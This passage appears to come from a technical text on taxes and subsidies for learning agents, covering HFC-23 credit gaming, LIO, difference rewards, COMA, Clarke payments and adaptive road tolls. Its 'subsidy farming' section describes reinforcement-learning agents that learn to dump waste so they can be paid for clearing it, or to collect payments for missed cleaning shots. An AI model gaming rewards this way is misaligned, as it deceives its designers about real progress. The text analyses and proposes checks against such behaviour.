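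Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, warned early on that the credits could be worth about $4.50 per kilogram of refrigerant, more than twice the cost of making it. It also feared that companies might build new plants just to earn credits. At one stage, according to the CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001*, 22 of these projects had received 52% of all the credits issued.

The scheme dealt with the entry problem by excluding new plants, but the baseline was harder to protect from manipulation. The main versions of the rules capped a plant's yearly credits at its highest past output of refrigerant multiplied by its lowest past waste rate or 3%, whichever was lower. Regulators used data up to 2004, although the programme had been public since 2003. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence from Michael Wara that plants increased their waste gas during that period.

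Plants also changed how they operated once crediting began. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that they made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits, and that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they produced. EIA (2010), an environmental campaign group, reported that two plants raised their waste rates once they could earn credits. One plant sharply cut or stopped production when it reached its yearly limit.

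Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported that, under a related scheme, waste gases rose sharply at two Russian plants between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013.

The CDM projects did not necessarily increase total emissions. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 of them, 11 in China and one in Mexico. The baselines stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant grew, so plants also destroyed gas for which they received no credit. In the most plausible case, plants received credit for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not otherwise have emitted, and destroyed 5,941 tonnes without credit.

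The two amounts almost cancel, but this depends on a forecast of what the plants would have emitted, and that forecast is based on one expert's suggestion. A lower forecast gives a net increase of about 8,000 tonnes, and a higher one gives a net decrease of 34,000 tonnes.

The buyers overpaid. The equipment to destroy the gas cost about $13.6 million, plus roughly $35,000 a year to run. One Chinese plant expected 10.4 million credits a year, which would bring in $52 million a year even at $5 each. Munnings and colleagues suggest paying for the equipment directly, which would cost less and remove the reason to make more waste.

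Carbon Market Watch (2010), a campaign group then called CDM Watch, asked the UN to revise the rules, objecting that they assumed plants would keep producing waste at their old rates until as late as 2030. The UN suspended the crediting method that year, and the European Union banned the credits from its carbon market from 2013, as the group's newsletter *HFC-23 saga continues* describes. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 treaty change, instead requires countries to destroy the gas as far as practicable.

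### Agents that learn to pay one another

Learning agents can also reward one another for helping. In 2020, Yang and colleagues introduced LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), which gives each agent an incentive function in addition to its ordinary policy. This function uses the other agents' actions to set a reward for each of them, between zero and a fixed maximum.

An agent cannot easily learn to give such rewards by ordinary trial and error. A reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts only results within the same episode, so LIO instead calculates how a reward will alter the recipient's next learning step.

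Let θⱼ be the numbers that determine recipient j's policy. The agents play an episode, and j then updates its policy by the policy gradient, the method described earlier:

new θⱼ = θⱼ + β · Σₜ ∇log πⱼ(aₜ) · Gⱼ(t)

β sets the size of the update, ∇log πⱼ(aₜ) is the direction of change that makes the action taken at step t more likely, and Gⱼ(t) is the return from step t onwards, including payments.

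The agents play a second episode with their new policies. Payer i then adjusts ηᵢ, the numbers that determine its incentive function, to increase

i's own return in the second episode − c × payments i made in the first

where c is the weight on the cost of paying. The calculation uses the chain rule:

effect of ηᵢ on i's return = Σⱼ (effect of ηᵢ on new θⱼ) × (effect of new θⱼ on i's return)

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who defects gains 1 and the other player loses 2. The recipient of a reward becomes more likely to cooperate whenever the reward for cooperating exceeds the reward for defecting by more than 1. Cooperation is worth 2 to the player giving the reward, so that player keeps widening the difference. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents end up cooperating.

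With two agents, the payer receives the entire external benefit of the other's action. In a larger group, each agent considers only its own share of the benefit and may rely on others to pay, so the payments can add up to less than the Pigovian subsidy.

Only LIO agents came close to the best totals in the small Escape Room games, and a group of five LIO agents that needed three at the lever also came close. The agents at the lever received payments for pulling it, while the agent at the door received almost nothing. But the payments didn't always cover the cost of pulling. When one LIO agent learned to pay an ordinary learner to pull the lever, the total approached 9 while the puller's average reward stayed below zero. By then the puller was used to pulling the lever and rarely tried anything else.

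In two-agent Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of a single controller trained on the joint reward. However, c, the weight on the payer's cost, was only 0.0001, so a payment of 2 counted as a cost of 0.0002. The result therefore shows that agents can learn whom to pay, but not that they would pay out of their own earnings. If c is too large, payments fall to zero before the agents learn what effect they have.

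Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) objected in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* that such payments add new reward to the game. In their method, agents instead give away part of what they earn. LIO performed poorly in all four of their larger games, including Cleanup with four agents.

LIO had trouble even in small games when the conditions changed. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues had fixed the direction agents faced, so an agent had to walk to the river to clean. When Hua and colleagues, whose method has a central planner set the payments, let two agents turn freely, LIO failed to learn efficient behaviour. It was unstable even when they fixed the agents' direction again.

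*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) changed the size of the rewards during training without changing which choices were selfish. Cooperation under LIO fell significantly in every game except a coin-collecting game with four players. Altmann and colleagues attribute the drop to learned payments that depend on the scale of the rewards. Yang and colleagues had capped payments at 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, so if all rewards grew fivefold, no payment could outweigh the gain of 5 from defecting. All three groups were promoting rival methods and may have tuned LIO less carefully than their own, but they found similar weaknesses in different games.

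### What subsidy farming would look like

Subsidy farming means creating a problem to collect the subsidy for solving it. Agents in Cleanup can't do this directly, because the waste appears by itself. But suppose an agent could dump a piece of waste without penalty and received 0.2 for each piece it cleared. By alternating between the two, it would earn 5 over a 50-step episode without helping any apples grow.

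An agent could learn to do this without planning it. The return after dumping includes the later payment for clearing, so training makes both actions more likely. The agent might also let natural waste build up if each shot of the cleaning beam would then clear more of it.

In LIO's results, an apple-collecting agent had begun after 40,000 episodes to pay its partner for cleaning shots that missed the waste. The partner no longer missed, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the payer had lost the ability to tell hits from misses. A recipient that discovered this mistake could have earned payments without cleaning any waste.

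A designer could check for farming much as Schneider did with the chemical plants, by switching the payments off in some episodes and seeing whether agents then create less waste. Charging 0.2 for each piece an agent dumps would remove the gain from dumping waste and then cleaning it up, but it would not stop an agent from waiting for natural waste to pile up.

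## Writing the tax into a learning agent's reward

A tax on a learning agent reduces its reward. To set the tax, the designer needs to know what reward the other agents would have received if the taxed agent had acted differently.

### The taxed reward

Let rᵢ(a) be agent i's own reward when the agents together take the actions a, and let W(a) be the sum of everyone's rewards, which is social welfare. The designer picks a default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. Write a′ for the same set of actions with agent i's replaced by the default. The tax is the loss that i's actual choice causes to the others:

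tax on i = Σ [rⱼ(a′) − rⱼ(a)], summed over every other agent j

If the others gain from the action, the tax is negative and works as a subsidy. Subtracting it from the agent's own reward gives

taxed reward of i = rᵢ(a) + Σ rⱼ(a) − Σ rⱼ(a′) = W(a) − Σ rⱼ(a′)

The last sum is calculated as if agent i took the default action, so i's actual action cannot change it. If i switches actions while the others keep theirs, its taxed reward therefore changes by exactly as much as social welfare.

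The difference reward is social welfare as it is, minus social welfare had the agent taken the default action:

difference reward of i = W(a) − W(a′)

taxed reward of i = difference reward of i + rᵢ(a′)

The extra term, rᵢ(a′), is what agent i would have received from the default action. Agent i can't influence this term either, so the two rewards create the same incentives.

For an agent responsible for a small part of an activity, the charge is close to Pigou's tax. In the competitive market used earlier to derive the rate, the best output was 32 units and the right tax was £16 a unit. If 32 firms made one unit each, and the default was to make nothing, each would pay £15.75. A single firm making all 32 units would pay £256, the total harm, instead of the £512 it would owe under Pigou's tax. On Pigou's two roads, the formula gives the marginal-cost toll.

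The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot influence the subtracted term. The carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 violated this condition, because a plant's own past waste helped set its baseline. The formula also omits any harm that no agent's reward reflects, a problem covered in a later section.

Even a correct tax does not guarantee the best outcome. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that agents with difference rewards play a potential game, in which a single quantity, here social welfare, rises whenever any one agent improves its own position. If there are finitely many combinations of actions and the agents take turns making improvements, they can't return to an earlier combination and must eventually stop, but they may stop before welfare reaches its maximum. In Escape Room with three agents, where two must pull the lever, suppose all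 three stay at the start. An agent that pulls alone loses 1 and helps nobody, so its taxed reward falls, and the group stays at 0 when it could have had 8.

### A prisoner's dilemma and a harmful shortcut

In an example prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The default action is to cooperate.

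Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 but cuts the other player's reward from 3 to 0, so the tax is 3 and the defector keeps 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Against a defector, defecting earns 1, but the other player gets 1 instead of 5. The tax is therefore 4, which leaves 1 − 4 = −3, less than the 0 from cooperating. With the tax, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

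| This player | Other player | Own reward | Tax | Taxed reward | Difference reward | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 4 | −3 | −3 | 2 |

Defecting lowers the taxed reward, the difference reward and social welfare by 1 each against a cooperator and by 3 each against a defector.

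If defecting were the default instead, cooperators would receive a subsidy of 3 or 4 and defectors would not be taxed. Cooperating would still be better by 1 or 3, but two cooperators would each get 6 instead of 3. The choice of default changes how much reward the agents gain or lose, but not their incentives.

The same calculation works when the harm spreads over several actors. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) describes six drivers who can each take either of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch, which takes 50 minutes plus one minute per driver. With three drivers on each route, every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

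The city then builds a link that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. The link takes 10 minutes plus one per driver. The first driver to try it needs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes and saves two. Others follow, and in equilibrium everyone needs 92 minutes, nine more than before, a result known as Braess's paradox.

That first driver adds 10 minutes to the trip of each of three people on the second narrow stretch and saves one minute for each of the two left on the wide stretch, for a net harm of 28 minutes. With the old route as the default, the driver's total for the shortcut is 81 minutes of travel plus a tax of 28, or 109 minutes. The driver therefore stays on the old route, and everyone's trip still takes 83 minutes.

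### Why a team reward teaches slowly

A simpler way to align the agents is to reward each of them with the total, W(a). This team reward differs from the difference reward only by a term the agent can't influence, so the equilibria are the same. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) calls such games strategically equivalent. But agents learn much faster from the difference reward.

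Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, showed this with a game about a bar. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go. A night with x guests is worth x·e^(−x/6) in total. This is low when the bar is empty, highest with six guests, and close to zero when the bar is packed. They compared three rewards:

- an even share of the value of the night the agent attended
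- the team reward, which was the value of the whole week
- the difference reward, with staying at home as the default action, which they called the "wonderful life" reward after Frank Capra's film

With the even share, a guest who joins six others receives 0.31 and lowers their combined reward by 0.34. The guest ignores that loss. In equilibrium, 24 agents turn up every night, and the week is worth about 3.1.

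The best possible week is worth about 13.2, with six guests on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. This arrangement is very unequal, but the difference reward supports it because one more guest on an already overcrowded night harms almost nobody.

Over 50 runs, agents reached the best result with either the team reward or the difference reward, but they needed 6,500 weeks with the team reward, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. In a second version, where only one night had any value, they needed 1,250 weeks with the team reward, five times as long as with the difference reward. With the even share, the results were very poor and got worse as the agents learned.

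Agents learn slowly from the team reward because it also depends on 167 other agents' choices. An agent can pick a good night and get a low reward because the others happened to pick badly that week, or pick a bad night and get a high one. These chance effects take many weeks to average out. In the difference reward, the six nights the agent did not attend cancel out, since they are worth the same with or without it. The designer can therefore calculate the difference reward from the attendance on the agent's own night alone.

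Wolpert and Tumer used a very simple learning method, and the exact ratios would change with a better one. Later tests also gave different results for how close agents with difference rewards get to the best total. Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, simulated 100 agents on a beach with six sections and the same kind of crowding. Agents with difference rewards did better than those with team rewards but never reached the best total. A method that grouped the sections and penalized crowding by group did better still.

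Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison and could not confirm the earlier result, because difference rewards did as well as the best groupings in their runs. They also found that grouping works well only if the designer already knows roughly how the agents should end up distributed.

### Finding out what would have happened

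Every version of the tax needs the rewards from a counterfactual, a situation that did not occur. For crowds, these rewards are easy to calculate. As Malialis and colleagues explain, the designer reduces the number of agents on the beach or the road by one. This requires a formula for how the reward depends on the size of the crowd.

Without a formula, the designer can reset a simulator to the same state, replace the agent's action with the default and run the step again. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that each agent needs its own extra simulation, so 100 agents need 100 extra simulations at every step. Some systems also can't easily be returned to an exact earlier state, including the real world and StarCraft, the game they used for testing.

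The designer could instead train a neural network to predict the rewards. This avoids running the simulations, but any errors in the predictions become errors in the tax. Someone still has to choose the default action, which is hard for an agent such as a soldier in a battle, who has no obvious way of doing nothing. Foerster and colleagues note that this choice is difficult in many applications.

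Their method, COMA, avoids both the extra simulations and the default action. It uses a critic, a network that estimates the total reward still to come. During training the critic sees the whole state and every agent's action. Once training is over, the agents no longer need it and act on their own observations. COMA compares the action an agent took with the average of what it might have done:

advantage of i's action = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b)·Q(s, a with b in place of i's action), summed over every action b open to i

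Q is the critic's estimate, s is the state and πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i picks b. Suppose the critic estimates 10 for attacking, 6 for retreating and 2 for stopping, and the agent picks these with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The average weighted by these probabilities is 7. Attacking gets an advantage of 3, retreating −1 and stopping −5, so training makes attacking more likely.

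The average changes as the policy changes, but at any moment it is the same whichever action the agent takes. Because the action probabilities add up to 1, subtracting this number for every action doesn't change the average learning step. It only makes the steps less noisy. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, any number that doesn't depend on the agent's own action can be used in place of the average.

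COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of the agent in question. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs. A critic that listed a value for every combination of actions would be far too large, with 100,000 outputs.

In 2017, Foerster and colleagues trained small StarCraft teams and ran each method 35 times. The table shows the average share of battles won.

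| Team | Separate critic for each agent (better of two versions) | Central critic without the counterfactual | COMA | Simple hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

Most of the improvement over separate critics usually came from giving a central critic full information. The counterfactual added another 4 to 10 percentage points. On the mixed team, all the learned methods did worse than a simple rule of advancing and attacking one enemy at a time. Foerster and colleagues expected more difficulty with large teams, because a central critic is harder to train for them.

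COMA was built for teams whose members share one reward. To use it as a tax on self-interested learners, a designer would have to train the critic on social welfare and give each agent the resulting advantage in place of its own reward.

Difference rewards also don't add up to what the group earned. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents produce 14 together, but their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which total 15, because agents that help one another each get credit for the same gain. Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over every possible group of the others, always add up to the group's total. Calculating them takes 16 comparisons for each agent in a team of five, but more than 500,000 in a team of 20. The extra computation is worthwhile when the aim is to divide earnings fairly, but a tax only has to give each agent the right incentive, which takes a single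 comparison.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Reward shaping means adding a term to an agent's reward to guide its learning. Designers usually do it to speed up learning, for example by giving a robot a little extra reward as it approaches its goal. They then have to make sure the robot still learns to reach the goal and doesn't just circle nearby collecting the extra reward.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) traces the standard solution to a 1999 paper. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

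F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the weight on future rewards. Over an episode, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel except the first and last. If the potential is zero at the end, the total added is −Φ(first state). This is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best.

Suppose a designer uses this in Cleanup and sets the potential to −0.2 for each piece of waste in the water. With γ at 1, an agent immediately gains 0.2 for clearing a piece and loses 0.2 for dumping one. An agent can't profit by dumping waste and clearing it again, so the scheme prevents subsidy farming. But it also can't make a selfish agent clean, because the amounts added over the episode come to the same total whatever the agent does. If staying in the apple field was best before, it is still best.

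*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the result to several agents. Potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of any general-sum stochastic game unchanged, and no other form of shaping does so in every game. Potential-based shaping can still affect which equilibrium the learners reach, as Garrido-Merchán notes. It could therefore help in a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

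A Pigovian tax has to change the equilibria, because its purpose is to replace the old ones. Hua and colleagues also call their learned tax reward shaping, but they use the term broadly, for any change to the reward. Adding the other agents' rewards changes which behavior maximizes the taxed reward, while subtracting the counterfactual only makes that reward easier to learn from.

The difference also affects how long the payments should last. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes PIES, a method that shrinks the added reward to zero by the end of training so that it can't distort the final policy. If a designer phased out a tax this way and the agents kept learning, the agents would return to the harmful behaviour.

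### Harm that arrives later

So far the tax has compared rewards within a single step. In Cleanup, clearing waste changes nobody else's reward at that step, so the subsidy for it would be zero. The designer has to compare returns over the whole episode instead. Suppose clearing one piece lets three more apples grow, which other agents pick 5, 10 and 15 steps later. If γ is 0.95, the subsidy should be 0.95⁵ + 0.95¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁵, or about 1.84.

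With Rⱼ for agent j's return in the actual episode, and Rⱼ′ for its return in an episode where agent i takes the default action at every step, the formula becomes

taxed return of i = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ − Σ Rⱼ′, with both sums over every other agent j

As long as the other agents keep the same policies, agent i can't influence the last sum.

Taxing each step separately, by comparing the agent's action with the default from its current state, can reward the agent for doing harm. Suppose the others lose 1 for each step that a mess remains in a ten-step episode. An agent makes the mess at step 1 and clears it up at step 2, so the others lose 1 in total. At step 1 the designer charges the agent 1. At step 2 the default is to leave the mess, which would make the others lose 9 over the remaining steps, so the agent receives a subsidy of 9. The agent gains 8 overall, even though it harmed the others. This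 happens because its own action at step 1 changed the baseline for step 2. Comparing whole episodes gives the correct charge of 1.

COMA makes a comparison at every step but does not have this problem. It uses each advantage only to adjust the probability of the action at that step and does not add it to the return from earlier actions. Making a mess gets a low advantage, even though clearing it up later gets a high one.

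Wolpert and Tumer's method avoids running a second episode. It takes the record of what happened, sets everything the agent's action could have affected to zero, and recalculates social welfare. Even if the altered record describes events that could never occur, the agent's reward still rises and falls with social welfare, because the agent has no influence over what remains.

They tested the idea on a simulated data network in which each router chose where to send packets, and heavy traffic slowed a router for some time afterwards. They roughly estimated what each choice affected by including the traffic going to the same destination in the same period and ignoring how other routers would react. The usual method, sending packets by the shortest path, had routing costs up to 32% higher, even though its routers had exact information about traffic and the learning routers did not. The learning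 routers also almost always avoided Braess's paradox.

### The Clarke payment and the cost of future actions

A designer who can read every agent's reward doesn't have to ask the agents what anything is worth to them. When the agents belong to different owners, those values may be private, and an agent might exaggerate them to get its way. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed between 1961 and 1973, deals with this. Each agent reports what every possible outcome is worth to it, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total. Each agent then pays

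Clarke payment of i = best total the others could have had without i − total the others get in the chosen outcome

In another example from Garrido-Merchán, three bidders compete for two items. The first bidder values item A at 6, the second values item B at 5, and the third values the pair at 9 but has no use for one item alone. The mechanism gives A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total value of 11. Without the first bidder, the other two could have had a total value of 9, with both items going to the third. With the first bidder present, they get 5, so the first bidder pays the difference, 4. By the same rule, the second pays 9 − 6 = 3 and the third pays nothing.

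After making the Clarke payment, an agent is left with the total value of the outcome minus a sum that its report can't affect. It therefore does best by reporting truthfully, which helps the mechanism find the outcome with the highest total. The taxed reward works for the same reason, and Garrido-Merchán treats the Clarke payment and the difference reward as the same formula.

The difference reward and the Clarke payment can lead to different charges, though, because the difference reward holds the other agents' actions fixed and the Clarke payment lets them change. If the first bidder disappeared and nobody else's items changed, A would go unused, the others' total value would still be 5, and the charge would be 0. The first bidder's harm to the others appears only when the third bidder is free to take both items.

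In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) use the Clarke payment to define social cost for a broad class of learning agents. The agents may use different learning methods and plan different distances ahead, and the environment may depend on everything that has happened so far. At each step, every agent submits a value for each combination of the agents' actions. The mechanism carries out the combination with the highest total value, and each agent receives its reward minus its Clarke payment.

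What an agent should submit depends on the future:

value of an action to i = expected rewards from now to i's planning horizon − expected Clarke payments after this step

The second term is the agent's future social cost. In one of the paper's examples, a factory makes one unit at each of two steps. Three agents value a unit at 100, 80 and 60, and the third arrives only in time for the second step. If the first agent takes the first unit, the second agent can still get the other one, but must pay 60 for keeping it from the third. The first agent therefore pays 60, the cost of making the second agent wait. A mechanism based only on the first step would charge 80, as if the second agent could no longer get a unit at all.

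Ng and colleagues proved that an agent does best by submitting its true values if all the other agents do the same. The ordinary VCG mechanism gives a stronger guarantee, since truthful reporting is best whatever the others report. Ng and colleagues also proved that if the other agents are truthful and all values are zero or more, no agent can expect to lose by taking part. They subtract payments when calculating social welfare, so their total is lower than a sum of untaxed rewards.

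The definition works only if the agents agree on what to include. In another example, two agents want the same treasure, which is worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first agent gets the treasure and pays 90. But if the first agent subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports 10, while the second ignores payments and reports 90, the treasure goes to the second agent, which values it less.

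Both guarantees also assume that every agent fully understands the environment and the mechanism, which Ng and colleagues call an extreme assumption. In practice, an agent would have to learn from experience how the environment responds and what payments to expect, and those payments change as the other agents learn.

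## Adjusting the tax while the agents learn

The right tax depends on what the agents do, which in turn depends on the tax. In the competitive market used earlier to derive the rate, a regulator could get very close to the right tax by repeatedly measuring the harm and adjusting the tax to match. On Pigou's two roads, the same method never settles. Without a toll, everyone takes the shortcut, and the measured harm is 1 hour. A toll of 1 empties the shortcut, so the next measurement is 0. The regulator then removes the toll, and everyone returns to the shortcut.

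The two cases differ in how strongly the measured harm responds to the tax. In the market, raising the tax by £4 lowers the marginal harm by £1, so each new measurement cuts the error to a quarter of its previous size. On the shortcut, raising the toll by 0.1 lowers the harm by 0.1, so the error never shrinks. Learning agents also take time to respond, so the designer may be measuring behaviour that still reflects an earlier tax.

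### Prices that follow behaviour

The VCG mechanism requires agents to report their preferences and follow instructions. A city can't easily check that a driver assigned a longer route takes it. In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002), the economist Sandholm therefore looked for tolls that work without reports or instructions. The planner in the paper sees only how many drivers are on each street, and doesn't know how much delay each driver would tolerate before staying home.

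To set a fixed Pigovian toll, the planner must know the best level of traffic in advance. The planner can avoid this requirement by charging the marginal external harm at the current level of traffic and updating the charge as traffic changes.

Pigou's roads show why this helps. Sharon and colleagues worked out the right toll on the shortcut for any mix of drivers going to the original town and to a nearer second destination. The toll should be 0.5 if more than half the drivers are going to the original town, and 0.25 if fewer than a quarter are. In between, any toll between 0.25 and 0.5 produces the best split, with all the drivers bound for the original town on the shortcut and all the others on the highway. A toll that always equals the share of drivers on the shortcut is right in all three cases, and the planner doesn't need to know where anyone is going.

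Sandholm assumes only that drivers change routes gradually and tend to move to better ones, not that they can work out the equilibrium. With a toll of x, the shortcut costs a driver 2x and the highway costs 1. Moving one more driver to the shortcut changes total travel time by 2x − 1, which is also the change in that driver's own cost. Drivers therefore gain by switching exactly when the switch reduces total travel time, so their adjustments bring traffic closer to the best split. Sandholm proved the same result for whole road networks. Once traffic has settled, the planner can fix the tolls at their current levels, and traffic will return to the best pattern after a disturbance.

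Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, extended the method to pollution, computer networks and the choice of when to travel. Departure times are harder to handle because early drivers delay later ones more than later drivers delay them. Without tolls, drivers who keep adjusting their departure times may never reach an equilibrium. The tolls create one and make the drivers converge to it.

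The result requires concavity, meaning that a mixture of two patterns of behaviour must do at least as well as the two do on average. Crowding problems usually satisfy this because spreading people out helps. Escape Room with three agents does not, because the total falls when one agent pulls the lever alone but rises when two pull it. For a public good, where each person's contribution benefits everyone, Lahkar and Mukherjee (2019) showed that agents also converge to the best outcome when each receives a payment equal to the externality, though the planner then pays out more than it collects.

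### Delta-tolling

Sandholm's planner still has to know how the delay on each street grows with traffic. Sharon and colleagues designed Delta-tolling in 2017 to work without this. It uses only a road's current travel time t and its free-flow time T, which is how long the road takes when it is empty:

toll = k·(t − T)

The multiplier k is the same for every road. The formula gives the toll in minutes, which the city converts into money at drivers' average value of time.

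The toll equals the marginal-cost toll if travel times follow a standard curve that traffic engineers use:

t = T·(1 + α·(v/c)ᵏ)

Here v is the traffic on the road, c is its capacity, and α and k are constants. For any one road, we can write this as t = T + A·vᵏ, where A collects the fixed numbers. Another unit of traffic adds k·A·vᵏ⁻¹ to the travel time, and all v units already on the road suffer that delay. Multiplying the two gives

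marginal-cost toll = v · k·A·vᵏ⁻¹ = k·A·vᵏ = k·(t − T)

The amount of traffic and the road's capacity drop out of the formula, so the city doesn't need to measure either. With the usual values of 0.15 for α and 4 for k, a road that takes 10 minutes when empty takes 11.5 at capacity, where the toll is worth 6 minutes. On Pigou's shortcut, T is 0 and k is 1, so the toll is x. If the shortcut takes x⁴ hours instead, the formula gives the toll of 0.8 found earlier.

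The proof fails if k differs between roads, because a single multiplier then charges too much on some and too little on others. The curve also leaves out traffic lights and queues that back up and block other streets.

Sharon and colleagues tested the method on two road networks. One is based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and has 76 links. The other covers downtown Austin, Texas, with 1,247 links and 62,836 trips over two hours of the morning peak. They used a static model, which assumes the standard curve, and a traffic-flow model, which treats traffic as a fluid and includes queues. The table shows the average trip time in minutes.

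| Network and model | No toll | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls, static | 20.74 | 20.09 | 19.98 | 19.95 | 19.96 |
| Sioux Falls, traffic flow | 24.74 | 20.28 | 20.08 | 19.92 | 20.26 |
| Austin, static | 21.92 | 21.81 | 21.79 | 21.78 | 21.79 |
| Austin, traffic flow | 20.67 | 16.06 | 15.64 | 15.82 | 17.39 |

In the static model, where the correct value of the multiplier k is 4, the tolls reached the best possible result after 11 rounds in Sioux Falls and 27 in Austin. But that result saved less than 4% of travel time in one city and less than 1% in the other. The tolls saved much more in the traffic-flow model, 19% and 24%, because fewer queues spilled back into other streets. There is no proof that the tolls are optimal in that model, and in Austin a k of 2 did slightly better than 4. The exact value mattered little, though, since even a k of 1 achieved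 more than 90% of the best saving in the table for each city.

Sharon and colleagues report the savings in travel time as 24% and 32%. Those figures match the table only if we calculate the minutes saved as a percentage of the shorter, tolled time instead of the original time. They also report social welfare gains of 26% in Sioux Falls and 33% in Austin, which allow for differences in how much drivers value their time. If they calculated these the same way, the true reductions in cost are about 21% and 25%.

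The simulated drivers knew every toll and could change route at each junction, which in practice would require navigation software. They could not cancel a trip or travel at another time, so the simulations leave out some of the ways a real toll reduces traffic. In *Network-wide adaptive tolling for connected and automated vehicles*, Sharon, Levin and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that they gave up provable optimality for a method that works with many kinds of traffic model. They also cite earlier studies in which tolls that ignored queues spilling back could make congestion worse.

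### Oscillation and smoothing

A toll based on current traffic can be wrong by the time drivers reach the road. Sharon and colleagues give an example on Pigou's two roads, where drivers choose a route using the latest travel times and tolls but set out one step later. At first the shortcut is empty and free, so everyone heads for it. When they get there, its travel time and toll are both 1. The next drivers see this and take the highway, which leaves the shortcut empty and free again, and traffic keeps switching back and forth forever. Traffic lights can cause a similar problem, because travel times, and therefore tolls, jump whenever a light turns red.

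Sharon and colleagues' remedy is to smooth the toll by moving it only part of the way towards its newly calculated value:

new toll = (1 − b)·old toll + b·newly calculated toll

The toll jumps straight to the new value if b is 1 and hardly moves if b is close to 0. In the traffic-flow simulations, a b of about 0.0001 gave the best results. Values near 1 did worse because of oscillation, and with values much smaller than 0.0001 the tolls stayed too low to matter.

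We can follow the update on the two roads if we assume that drivers reach equilibrium between toll changes. With a toll of p on the shortcut, drivers join it until x + p = 1, so the share who use it is 1 − p. That is also the marginal harm, and the update becomes

new p = (1 − b)·p + b·(1 − p) = (1 − 2b)·p + b

The toll stops changing only at 0.5, which is the right toll. Each update multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2b. The table shows what happens when the toll starts at 0.

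| b | Start | 1st update | 2nd update | 3rd update | 4th update | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | swings between 0 and 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.756 | 0.295 | settles at 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | stays at 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.244 | 0.295 | settles at 0.5 |

With b at 0.1, the toll takes 18 updates to come within 0.01 of the right value. A b of 0.5 is ideal here, but a designer would have to know how drivers respond to know that. A smaller b is slower but safer, because 0.5 would be too large on a road that jams more suddenly. For example, if the shortcut takes x⁴ hours, the marginal harm under a toll of p is 4·(1 − p), and each update multiplies the error by 1 − 5b, so the toll settles only if b is below 0.4.

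Smoothing the toll isn't enough if drivers overreact. In Sharon and colleagues' example, the shortcut's travel time also swings between 0 and 1. Drivers who all act on the latest travel time would keep switching even if the toll barely moved. Some drivers have to keep their old route for a while, or traffic has to settle before the toll changes again.

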